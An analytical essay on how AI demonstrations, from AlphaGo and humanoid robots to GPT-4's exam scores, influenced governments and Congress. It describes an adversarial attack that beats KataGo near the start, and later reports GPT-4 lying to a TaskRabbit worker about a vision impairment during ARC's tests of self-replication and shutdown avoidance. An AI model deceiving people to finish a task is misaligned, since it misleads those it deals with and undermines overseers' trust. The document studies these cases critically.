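DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, so later researchers tested KataGo, a free program that uses the same general approach and plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

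The attack exploits how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a ring. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small, safe group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as secure until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other top programs, though less often.

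Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried three ways to repair the weakness, including training on the attack and using a different type of neural network. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally, so these experiments don't make Lee's defeat any less real. They show that a program can be far better than people at a game on average and still lose in positions that a decent club player would handle. Five games against one champion were unlikely to reveal that, because Lee was trying to play good Go and had no chance to practise against AlphaGo beforehand.

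### South Korea's AI fund

Two days after the match ended on 15 March 2016, President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting with AI experts and officials, where she described AlphaGo as a wake-up call. The government announced the same day that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported that Samsung, Hyundai and four other large companies would join a new research centre.

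Much of the plan behind the fund existed before the AlphaGo match. South Korea had started Exobrain, a ten-year AI software project, in 2013. 오, 윤 and colleagues (2015) delivered a national AI policy study, *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*, to the government's science advisory council in December 2015, three months before the match. They complained of low investment and the lack of a national support system, and proposed a committee to coordinate the ministries' separate plans.

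The science ministry was also working on AI before Lee lost. On 14 March China News Service's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* (2016) linked the ministry's new five-person AI team to AlphaGo's first three wins. But the team had formally started the previous week, when the first game was played, so officials had probably planned it earlier. The report also said a large AI plan would appear the following month. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published before the fund was public, mentioned a research institute due in the first half of the year and said the ministry had decided to speed up its work. The announcement on 17 March therefore came perhaps a few weeks earlier than planned.

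The money was also less new than it sounded. 이's *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper from the state institute that evaluates science spending, projected that existing programmes would cost 744 billion won by 2020 anyway. That left about 260 billion won, roughly a quarter of the headline figure, for anything additional. In August the government added a separate AI project of 768 billion won. Ministries and companies soon competed for the funds, in some cases by presenting existing projects as AI.

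이 nevertheless assumed that the match had prompted the March strategy by raising public interest, and the president's words and the hurried meeting suggest the same. AlphaGo probably determined the plan's date and publicity, and may have increased its funding, but it had much less to do with the decision to have a plan.

### China's national plan

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, sixteen months after the match in Seoul and two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan a year, about $150 billion. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) calls Lee's defeat a turning point in how China saw AI. Two professors who had advised on the plan described the defeat as a "Sputnik moment",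 after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and said it made officials reconsider their strategy.

Their testimony is the best evidence that AlphaGo mattered, because they were close to the drafting. But they were speaking in hindsight, and AI researchers stood to benefit from the story that China had to catch up. The push for a national AI program seems to have begun before the match. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, the search company, had publicly proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015. In the issue that quoted Lin's warning, a day after the first game, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that the academy was already launching a plan called AI 2.0, which it must have begun preparing before the match.

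AI 2.0 was one of the efforts that led to the national plan. The academy brought together an expert committee for it on 1 September 2016, and the science ministry had asked the academy to draft a strategy to 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to a list of fifteen large science projects it had announced the previous July. Ding cites this late addition as a sign of how recently AI had become a top-level priority. The timing also fits the idea that AlphaGo raised the priority of work already in progress.

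China also had reasons for its AI plan that were unrelated to Go. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers traces the plan to a long tradition of using science and technology to solve economic and social problems, such as the cost of health care for an ageing population. Triolo and Webster add that the science ministry was losing influence and could regain some by running an AI programme.

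Japan and the United States, whose own champions had not just lost to AlphaGo, offer a rough comparison, though officials in both countries had surely heard of the match. SPRi, the institute that produced the AlphaGo slides, lists a Japanese AI strategy council launched in April 2016 and two American AI plans that October, followed by a report on AI and the economy. Deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo's networks, had been improving speech and image recognition for several years, and most large economies would probably have adopted AI strategies by about 2018 without the match. The effect of AlphaGo is clearer in South Korea, where the response took two days, than in China, where it took more than a year and passed through several ministries.

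### Were the governments misled?

Whether the match misled officials depends on what they inferred from it. If they concluded that AI was advancing faster than experts had expected, the match was good evidence. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (김, 안 and 추, 2016), published a month earlier, reported that people had expected humans to stay ahead at Go for some time, even after computers won at chess and quizzes. AlphaGo had just beaten the European champion five games to nil. A government is right to revise its view of the field when a system does something years ahead of forecasts.

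The match gave little support to the idea that AI would soon transform industry or daily life. In March 2016, Xin Yingmei, the head of a Chinese technology company, predicted that AI would change people's lives in about five years. She was roughly right, but the systems that reached the general public at the end of 2022 were language models trained on huge amounts of text, which nobody could have foreseen from a game of Go. Reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo had used in playing against itself, later became important for training those models in mathematics and programming, but officials in 2016 could not have known that either.

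The South Korean government also had a stronger argument for investment than Lee's defeat. The Korea Herald's *Reality check*, an editorial written after the match, credited the match with waking policymakers to the country's technology gap. But its figures came from a 2015 report by a state institute, which rated South Korea's AI technology at 75 points against 100 for the United States and estimated that the country was two years behind. The government had had this evidence for months, and the match added public attention.

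Attention is a poor guide to what to fund. AlphaGo was mainly a success for machine learning. Yet by 이's count, South Korea's government spent 135.2 billion won on AI research in 2016, of which 2.9 billion went to machine learning and 47.6 billion to brain science. The experts 이 surveyed ranked machine learning first among the core technologies, and 이 recommended it as one of the main uses for the new funding.

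On balance, both governments were right to invest, though partly for a weak reason. Any mistake they made did little harm, because a research programme can succeed even if Go skill transfers to nothing else. MD Anderson had much less room for error because it had paid for a particular system to do a particular job. According to MLex's *South Korea to sharply increase AI, future-tech funding in 2027* (2026), South Korea's cabinet approved plans in September 2026 for 9.4 trillion won of AI funding in 2027 alone. That is more than nine times what the country promised after Lee's defeat for the whole period to 2020.

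## Humanoid robots at parliaments and official events

A humanoid robot that can walk into a room and greet the guests looks as though it could also clear the table or mind a child. AlphaGo did not give this impression. It had no body, so a DeepMind engineer sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed its stones, and anyone watching could see that the program only played Go. Between 2017 and 2026, humanoids appeared at the United Nations, before two committees of the British Parliament and at the White House. They mostly delivered prepared speech, and none of them did any physical work.

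### Why a human shape misleads

Human skills tend to go together, so we can assume that an adult who can cross a room and welcome people in eleven languages can also load a dishwasher. This inference is unreliable for a robot, because separate programs often control speech, balance and grasping, and one can be excellent while another barely works. In 2018, Kerstin Haring and colleagues used the term "form function attribution bias" for the error of judging what a robot can do from how it looks. It is close to the confusion of performance with competence that Brooks described.

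An audience may also be unable to tell what kind of performance it is watching. Speech is the easiest part to prepare, because someone can write the words beforehand and the robot needs only a loudspeaker and a moving mouth. Engineers can also rehearse movement. A robot that repeats a fixed sequence of gestures, or walks a route they have tested, may still correct its own balance but makes few other decisions.

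In remote operation, a person watches through the robot's cameras and moves its body. A demonstration of this kind is good evidence of what the motors and hands can do, but the person supplies the judgement. Remote operation need not be deceptive. Gizmodo's *Was This Really the First Humanoid Robot at the White House?* recalls that President Obama met the disability advocate Alice Wong in 2015 through a telepresence robot, and the point of the machine was that she was operating it. Many robots also learn through remote operation. A test designer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. Footage of this training can look just like footage of the trained robot working on its own.

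Household work mostly requires a robot to handle objects autonomously. It has to find an object without being told where it is, choose a grip, and recover if the object slips or folds. A speech and a walk provide almost no evidence that a robot can do this.

### Sophia at the United Nations and in Riyadh

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, built the robot Sophia with a rubbery face that can smile, frown and turn towards a speaker. On 11 October 2017, Sophia took part in a United Nations meeting in New York on technology and sustainable development. Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General, asked what the UN could do for people without internet access or electricity. The robot's reply included the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed.

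Two weeks later, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Sophia at an investment conference in Riyadh. He announced as breaking news that Saudi Arabia was giving the robot citizenship. Sophia immediately responded with a polished, almost certainly prewritten speech of thanks for being the first robot to receive it.

Ben Goertzel, then Hanson's chief scientist, explained the software to reporters that November. Sophia could recite text its operators had loaded, choose among stored replies as a chatbot, or run experimental AI research software. There is no sign that the presenters in New York or Riyadh told their audiences which they were hearing. Goertzel said that none of it was AGI, but he defended its effect on the public. He said a smiling robot face made people feel that human-level AI might be near, and he considered it a smaller mistake to think such AI had already arrived than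 to think it never would.

Saudi officials probably did not believe Sophia had a mind. They were using the same conference to promote Neom, a planned $500 billion city, and never explained what rights or duties the robot's citizenship carried. The United Nations Development Programme made Sophia an "Innovation Champion" that November, which also looks like publicity. These honours may still have misled people elsewhere, because citizenship and a United Nations title look like official judgements about what the robot is.

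### Electronic personhood

The European Parliament had already taken up the legal status of robots eight months before Sophia's visit to New York, in a resolution of 16 February 2017 that passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option, "in the long run", was to treat the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

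In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They wrote that the idea rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". They also blamed science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements", a description that fits the news of Sophia's citizenship less than six months earlier. They argued that neither existing model of legal personhood suited robots, because the human model would give a robot rights such as dignity and citizenship, while the corporate model would still require people to direct it.

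The resolution's defenders had practical reasons. Someone injured by a machine that learns from its own experience may be unable to prove that the manufacturer, owner or user was at fault. An electronic person with its own fund or insurance could pay the victim, and the law already treats companies as persons without claiming that they think. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the resolution, said in 2018 that she was unsure whether electronic personhood was a good idea but wanted the Commission to consider every option.

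The text supports the defenders more than the letter suggests. It says that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The charge of overvaluation fits the preamble better, since it mentions Frankenstein's monster and the possibility that AI will surpass human intellect. A more serious problem, whatever robots can do, is that they own nothing. A person or company therefore has to provide the money for a robot's victims, and compulsory insurance can do that without a new kind of legal person. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could also use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

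### Pepper and Ai-Da in the British Parliament

On 16 October 2018 the House of Commons Education Committee questioned Pepper, a child-sized robot on wheels made by SoftBank Robotics, for an inquiry into automation and skills. Robert Halfon, the chair, asked what place people would have in the coming industrial revolution. The answer was that robots would play an important part but that the world would always need people's soft skills.

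Pepper's hosts at Middlesex University had programmed its answers before the session. Press reports mentioned this, but anyone who saw only a clip would have watched a committee chair ask a machine a difficult question and get a sensible reply. Halfon had said beforehand that the visit was meant to show the potential of robotics and its effect on skills. It showed little of either, because the answers were scripted.

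The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more careful on 11 October 2022, when it heard from Ai-Da, a robot with a woman's face that makes drawings and paintings. People watching learned more about what they were seeing than at the other three appearances. Baroness Stowell, the chair, opened by explaining that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that Aidan Meller, the gallery owner behind the project, was responsible for its statements. The committee had sent its questions in advance, so Meller's team had time to prepare the answers, although a language model generated Ai-Da's speech and a person had not necessarily written every sentence.

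Partway through, Ai-Da stopped working. Meller restarted it and put sunglasses on it, explaining that it could pull odd faces after a reset. The breakdown was a fault in one machine and had no bearing on how well language models could answer questions. Seven weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which replied to whatever users typed. Any member of the Lords who had judged conversational AI by Ai-Da's prepared answers and breakdown would have badly underestimated it.

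### The robot beside Melania Trump

On 25 March 2026, Melania Trump walked along a red carpet to the East Room of the White House with Figure 03, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure AI. The guests at her summit on children, education and technology were spouses of leaders from around the world. *Enter Melania Trump, escorted by humanoid robot* (Superville, 2026) reports that the robot went round the panellists' table to the centre of the room, paused, introduced itself as "a humanoid built for the United States of America", greeted the guests in eleven languages and walked back the way it had come. CNN (2026) described the robot's walk as tentative and said the audience was silent and seemed stunned.

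Newser's *Melania Trump Welcomes 'Humanoid Guest'* (2026) called the speech "carefully scripted", and remarks that thanked the hosts and named the summit could hardly have been improvised. It is less clear whether the robot walked on its own, followed a rehearsed route, took directions from a person out of sight, or did some of each. The official White House account and the reports by CNN and Superville give no information on this or on who wrote the speech. A rule against undisclosed staging would have settled both questions.

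The first lady concluded that AI would "very soon" move from mobile phones to useful humanoids, and asked the guests to imagine a robot teacher called Plato that would adapt to a pupil's pace, knowledge and emotional state. The White House listed humanoid educators in the home as one of the three pillars of her address, though it announced no programme to buy or test them. She also said that caution had to balance optimism and that children's safety was paramount.

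Nobody at the summit saw the robot teach, answer an unexpected question or notice how a child felt. The more plausible part of her idea does not require a robot, because a language model can already tutor a pupil through a tablet. A body would matter for physical help. Figure markets the robot for laundry, cleaning and washing dishes, but the guests did not see it do any of these jobs.

### Measured robot skill in late 2026

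By November 2026 there were much better ways to find out what a humanoid could do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted every task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

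The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts. Every model tested could reliably walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts across the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

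The models had mastered walking, the skill the White House guests saw, but mostly failed at two of the chores for which Figure sells its robot. These results don't measure Figure 03, because Figure trains its own control software. The company has published videos of its robots folding laundry and loading a dishwasher, but the videos don't give a success rate. Results also depend on how a model is connected to a robot. Anthropic found that earlier language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

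The other prominent result came from factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling robots. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Apollo 2 humanoids running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The parts were loose metal brackets, which the robots sorted into containers at plants in Hungary and Germany (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

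The companies called this a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the number of trials, the duration or the pace of the line. Without the number of trials, nobody can tell how precise the 96% figure is. If the robot succeeded 24 times in 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 would make a rate below about 94% unlikely. It is also unclear whether a success was one bracket or a whole set. If it was one bracket, and errors were independent, the robot would complete a set of twenty without a mistake about 44% of the time.

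### Why neither figure describes a household robot

The 61% is an average over tasks that have little in common. A household robot with the same skills would use an abacus perfectly but be unable to do the washing. The test also took place in a simulation, where a dropped plate does no damage and no child or dog walks past. The 96% comes from real hardware, but for one job with rigid parts, known containers and a set order. A home has thousands of different objects, many of them soft, fragile or half hidden, and nobody arranges them for the robot.

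DeepMind's own results show that the bracket figure transfers poorly to other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model, released in July, was even more uneven. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that it could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, though most people would think of these as the same job in reverse.

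These figures will soon be out of date. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot, with thirty attempts at each of sixteen tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, finds similar progress across five benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts rose from a quarter to 43% in the three months to November. Most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow. But someone who concluded from Figure 03's shaky walk in March that useful household robots were decades away would have had as little evidence as the first lady had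 for saying "very soon".

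## GPT-4 and the United States Congress in 2023

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, so members of Congress could try it themselves, without a presenter choosing the task. By spring 2023, many had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who showed them what the chatbot could do. In March, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and published its scores on exams written for people, along with a safety test in which the model lied to a worker.

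### Altman's demonstrations

By June 2023 Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). On 15 May he spoke at a dinner in the Capitol for about 60 House members of both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, hosted the dinner. With ChatGPT on a big screen, Altman typed "Write a bill about naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu", then asked for a speech in which Johnson would introduce it. Lieu found the answers convincing. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported that another person in the room described the members as "riveted".

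Unlike Pepper at the House of Commons, ChatGPT wrote its answers live, and Altman also took questions. But the two prompts, for a bill to name a post office and a joke speech, were unlikely to expose ChatGPT's best-known weakness, fluent false statements. Bills that name post offices are highly formulaic, and people rarely fact-check a joke speech. Members learned that ChatGPT could imitate congressional prose, but they could not tell whether it could amend a tax law without mistakes, though naming a post office and amending a tax law might both look like "drafting a bill".

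Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee the next day. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, sat silent while a clone of his voice read an opening statement that ChatGPT had written, according to The Washington Times (2023). The audience learned more from this than from the dinner, because one convincing fake is enough to show that such fakes are possible.

Altman's written testimony was much more measured than the dinner. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called AI models "large-scale statistical prediction machines", compared them to the auto-complete on a phone and warned that the most likely words are not always accurate. He also wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content. That figure means little without GPT-3.5's rate. GPT-4 would be right 70% of the time if GPT-3.5 was right half the time, but 98% of the time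 if GPT-3.5 was right 70% of the time.

The senators were unusually friendly. Newsio (2023) reported that one asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules for his own industry. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert. Congress also learned from other sources. Goba (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*, mentions that House Speaker Kevin McCarthy had taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course.

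### Murphy's claims about chemistry

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told his at least one million Twitter followers that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He then made several more claims, which varied widely in quality.

OpenAI's staff gathered the text that ChatGPT learned from and ran its training, so it did not teach itself. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a program adjusts it to predict better. The chemistry was not advanced either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for AP Chemistry, an exam that American pupils take for university credit. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 2 out of 5, and GPT-4 scored 4. One of OpenAI's testers did get GPT-4 to find purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug, a more specialised task, but only after connecting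 it to chemistry software and databases.

Murphy then wrote that chemistry "wasn't built into the model". It is true that nobody wrote chemical rules into the program, the way the Georgetown linguists had written rules for Russian in 1954, but the model learned chemistry from its training text, which contained a great deal of it.

His next claim, "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry", was the most defensible. OpenAI reported that it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams. The model's ability seemed to come mainly from general training on text, since it averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections before later tuning and 74.0% after. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On one reasoning task,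 for example, earlier models had got worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Scientists have since had the same surprise. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes how the physicist Lupsasca watched ChatGPT work through his own black-hole calculations in under 30 minutes in 2025, although OpenAI had not taught it complex physics. Still, developers often train models for particular skills. OpenAI had mixed practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks into GPT-4's training. Shaastra's *The chemistry chatbot* (2024) reports that the chemists Berend Smit and Kevin Jablonka had to refine GPT-3 before it rivalled conventional machine learning on chemistry tasks.

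Murphy's worst error was to write that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". OpenAI chose what to train the model on and released it to the public as a chatbot. A senator who believes the program made these choices may overlook the company, which is the only one of the two that a law can bind. The post ended, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." That is a judgement about policy, which an explanation of how ChatGPT works cannot disprove.

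### What the critics said

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist quoted earlier, replied that Murphy's description was "dangerously misinformed" and added, "Every sentence is incorrect." Other researchers also objected. The Daily Beast reported that Grady Booch, a software engineer, wrote, "That is simply not true."

Murphy replied that he was using shorthand, and accused his critics of trying to "terminology shame" policymakers who wanted to regulate AI. He wrote that his real concern was the outsourcing of so many human functions to machines. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) regretted her tone but found the accusation strange, because she and many of the other critics also wanted AI companies to be more open and accountable.

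Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, thought Murphy was sincere but had fallen for other people's rhetoric. He told VentureBeat that ChatGPT's design encouraged the mistake by showing three dots, as if it were thinking, and producing words one at a time, as if someone were typing. He also complained of a "show-and-tell" about AI in Washington and San Francisco. Murphy had not named a source for his claim, so it is unclear whether he got it from such an event.

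The critics were right about agency, but "every sentence" was an overstatement, and some of their explanations could lead people to underestimate the system. Mitchell described it as a statistical model of its training text. The linguist Emily Bender told Gizmodo (2023) that such systems are designed to mimic human communication and not "to actually understand the language much less reason". She had earlier coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a program that stitches words together by probability without reference to meaning. A layperson could easily conclude from these descriptions that ChatGPT produced a sort of average of the chemistry texts it had seen, and so could only answer questions those texts already answered, though none of the critics called it a mere averaging machine.

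OpenAI's results count against that conclusion. OpenAI searched the training data for the exam questions and found about 18% of the multiple-choice questions from AP Chemistry. GPT-4 got 71.7% of all the questions right and 71.4% of those the search had not found, so simply copying answers to the questions it did find does not explain the score. The search looked for exact strings of characters, so it would have missed reworded questions, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat it.

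The phrase "statistical model" also describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equally well, though GPT-3.5 did poorly at AP Chemistry and GPT-4 did well. It describes how developers build a model and does not set a limit on what the model can do. Altman used almost the same words to the Senate, though he had every reason to promote his product. A legislator can find out whether a model answers chemistry questions correctly without settling the philosophical question of whether it understands chemistry. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models* later tested models on more than 2,700 questions. The best models beat the best human chemists in the study on average, yet they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. The high average would have surprised anyone who relied on the parrot comparison in 2023, and those who relied on Murphy's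 post would not have expected the basic failures.

### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI listed 34 exam results for GPT-4, and the one that became famous was from a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 passed "with a score around the top 10% of test takers", while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

The other results looked much more uneven. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, solved 3 of 45 hard problems on another programming site and scored 2 out of 5 in AP English Language. It did better on a mathematics contest for pupils in their last years of school than on an easier one for younger pupils, although OpenAI warned that those percentiles were very uncertain. The full list gave a fair picture of GPT-4's skills, but OpenAI put the bar exam in the report's opening summary, and the press repeated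 it. All these scores are now out of date. By METR's measurements, summarised by Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while GPT-5 in August 2025 could complete tasks that take about 3 hours, and later models have gone further.

The Uniform Bar Exam has 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for a written part. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the written part. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* pointed out that this is a clear pass even in Arizona, which has a high pass mark of 273. OpenAI's claim that the score was near the 90th percentile is harder to justify, because the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had not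 given a source for its figure.

The law professor Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, mentioned in a footnote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's figure probably came from that chart. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

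July candidates also include people resitting the exam, so Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates. Their average is 287.6 points, and he assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. He worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York with the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z.

Here μ is the average, x is the pass mark, and z is how many standard deviations from the average the pass mark must be to produce the known share of failures. His table implies a standard deviation, σ, of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than 62% of first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of every 69 people who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results section agrees with this arithmetic.)

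| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their paper had mostly compared GPT-4 with the average candidate, and GPT-4 still beats the average. The last row is also a hard test, because half of all newly qualified lawyers are below the 50th percentile of their own group. But most people would take "top 10% of test takers" to mean that GPT-4 outscored nine in ten law graduates, and that was very probably false. Even so, the models rose from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile in one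 generation, so a legislator who concluded that they were improving very fast was right.

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but he had more doubts about the written part because the people who marked the essays had not followed the official procedure. He posted the first version of his paper on 18 May 2023, two days after Altman's testimony, so senators at the hearing had only OpenAI's figure.

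Even a correct percentile would not measure legal work. The exam covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions in their work. A model also has an advantage in a closed-book test because it was trained on so much legal text. A person who passes can usually also interview a client, notice a missing document and check that a cited case exists, but nobody had tested whether GPT-4 could do those things. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Illinois Tech, Katz's university, ignored it when it announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that AI could perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans".

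### The worker and the CAPTCHA

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could gain resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reported the results in GPT-4's system card, which included a short example. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

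*The TaskRabbit example*, the fuller account by the testers at ARC Evals, describes how much the researchers helped the model. They told it to hire a person and gave it an account and money. A researcher operated the web browser, carrying out the actions that the model wrote. When the model met a CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve it. Without these details, readers could easily imagine that the model got stuck, thought of hiring a human and did so by itself.

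The model, however, came up with the lie itself. Its instructions asked it to reason out loud, but nobody suggested the false excuse. The lie achieved little, because the site asked for a second CAPTCHA and the time limit ran out before the model could enter the worker's answer. The researchers had helped the model deliberately, to explore abilities just beyond what models could then do. Overall, they found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself and gaining resources, though they had tested early versions and said more work was needed.

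The story changed as people repeated it. In The Spectator Australia, a political commentator wrote that the chatbot had lied "to protect itself", although the lie served only to complete its task. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, listed the test as an incident that had allegedly harmed the worker. Futurism made the opposite mistake and reported that the testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot, in which case the lie would not be evidence of unprompted deception. The test showed that a 2023 model could deceive someone without being told to when the truth might have interfered with its task. One conversation cannot show how often that would happen, and this one was no evidence that GPT-4 could run such a scheme alone.

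The press reported the story widely, but it is hard to show that it changed any legislator's mind. In his written testimony, Altman mentioned the Alignment Research Center's evaluation only as an example of outside testing.

### What Congress did

ChatGPT helped put AI on the agenda in Congress. Arms Control Association's *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* connects it with a debate that included a Senate hearing on 19 April 2023. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023) records that two Senate committees held hearings on AI on 16 May. Senator Michael Bennet had written to OpenAI and four other companies in March, but Akin's *Democratic Senator Michael Bennet (D-CO) Sends Letter to AI Companies* (2023) shows that he asked about chatbots' effects on children, not exam scores.

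There is no good evidence that the bar exam figure, the CAPTCHA story or Murphy's post led to a law. Murphy's later work on AI has not depended on his account of chemistry. In a 2025 essay described in *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025), he accused AI companies of racing to replace workers, much the same worry he had raised in his reply to the critics. A later bill from his office opposed President Trump's attempt to discourage states from regulating AI.

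Altman's testimony is more directly connected to a legislative proposal. He suggested independent audits and a new agency to license large models, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law that included a licensing body. They may have reached that idea without him, and the outline never became law. Altman next testified to the Senate in May 2025. He warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025), and the senators were again mostly friendly.

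## The GPT-5 launch of August 2025 and the belief that progress had stalled

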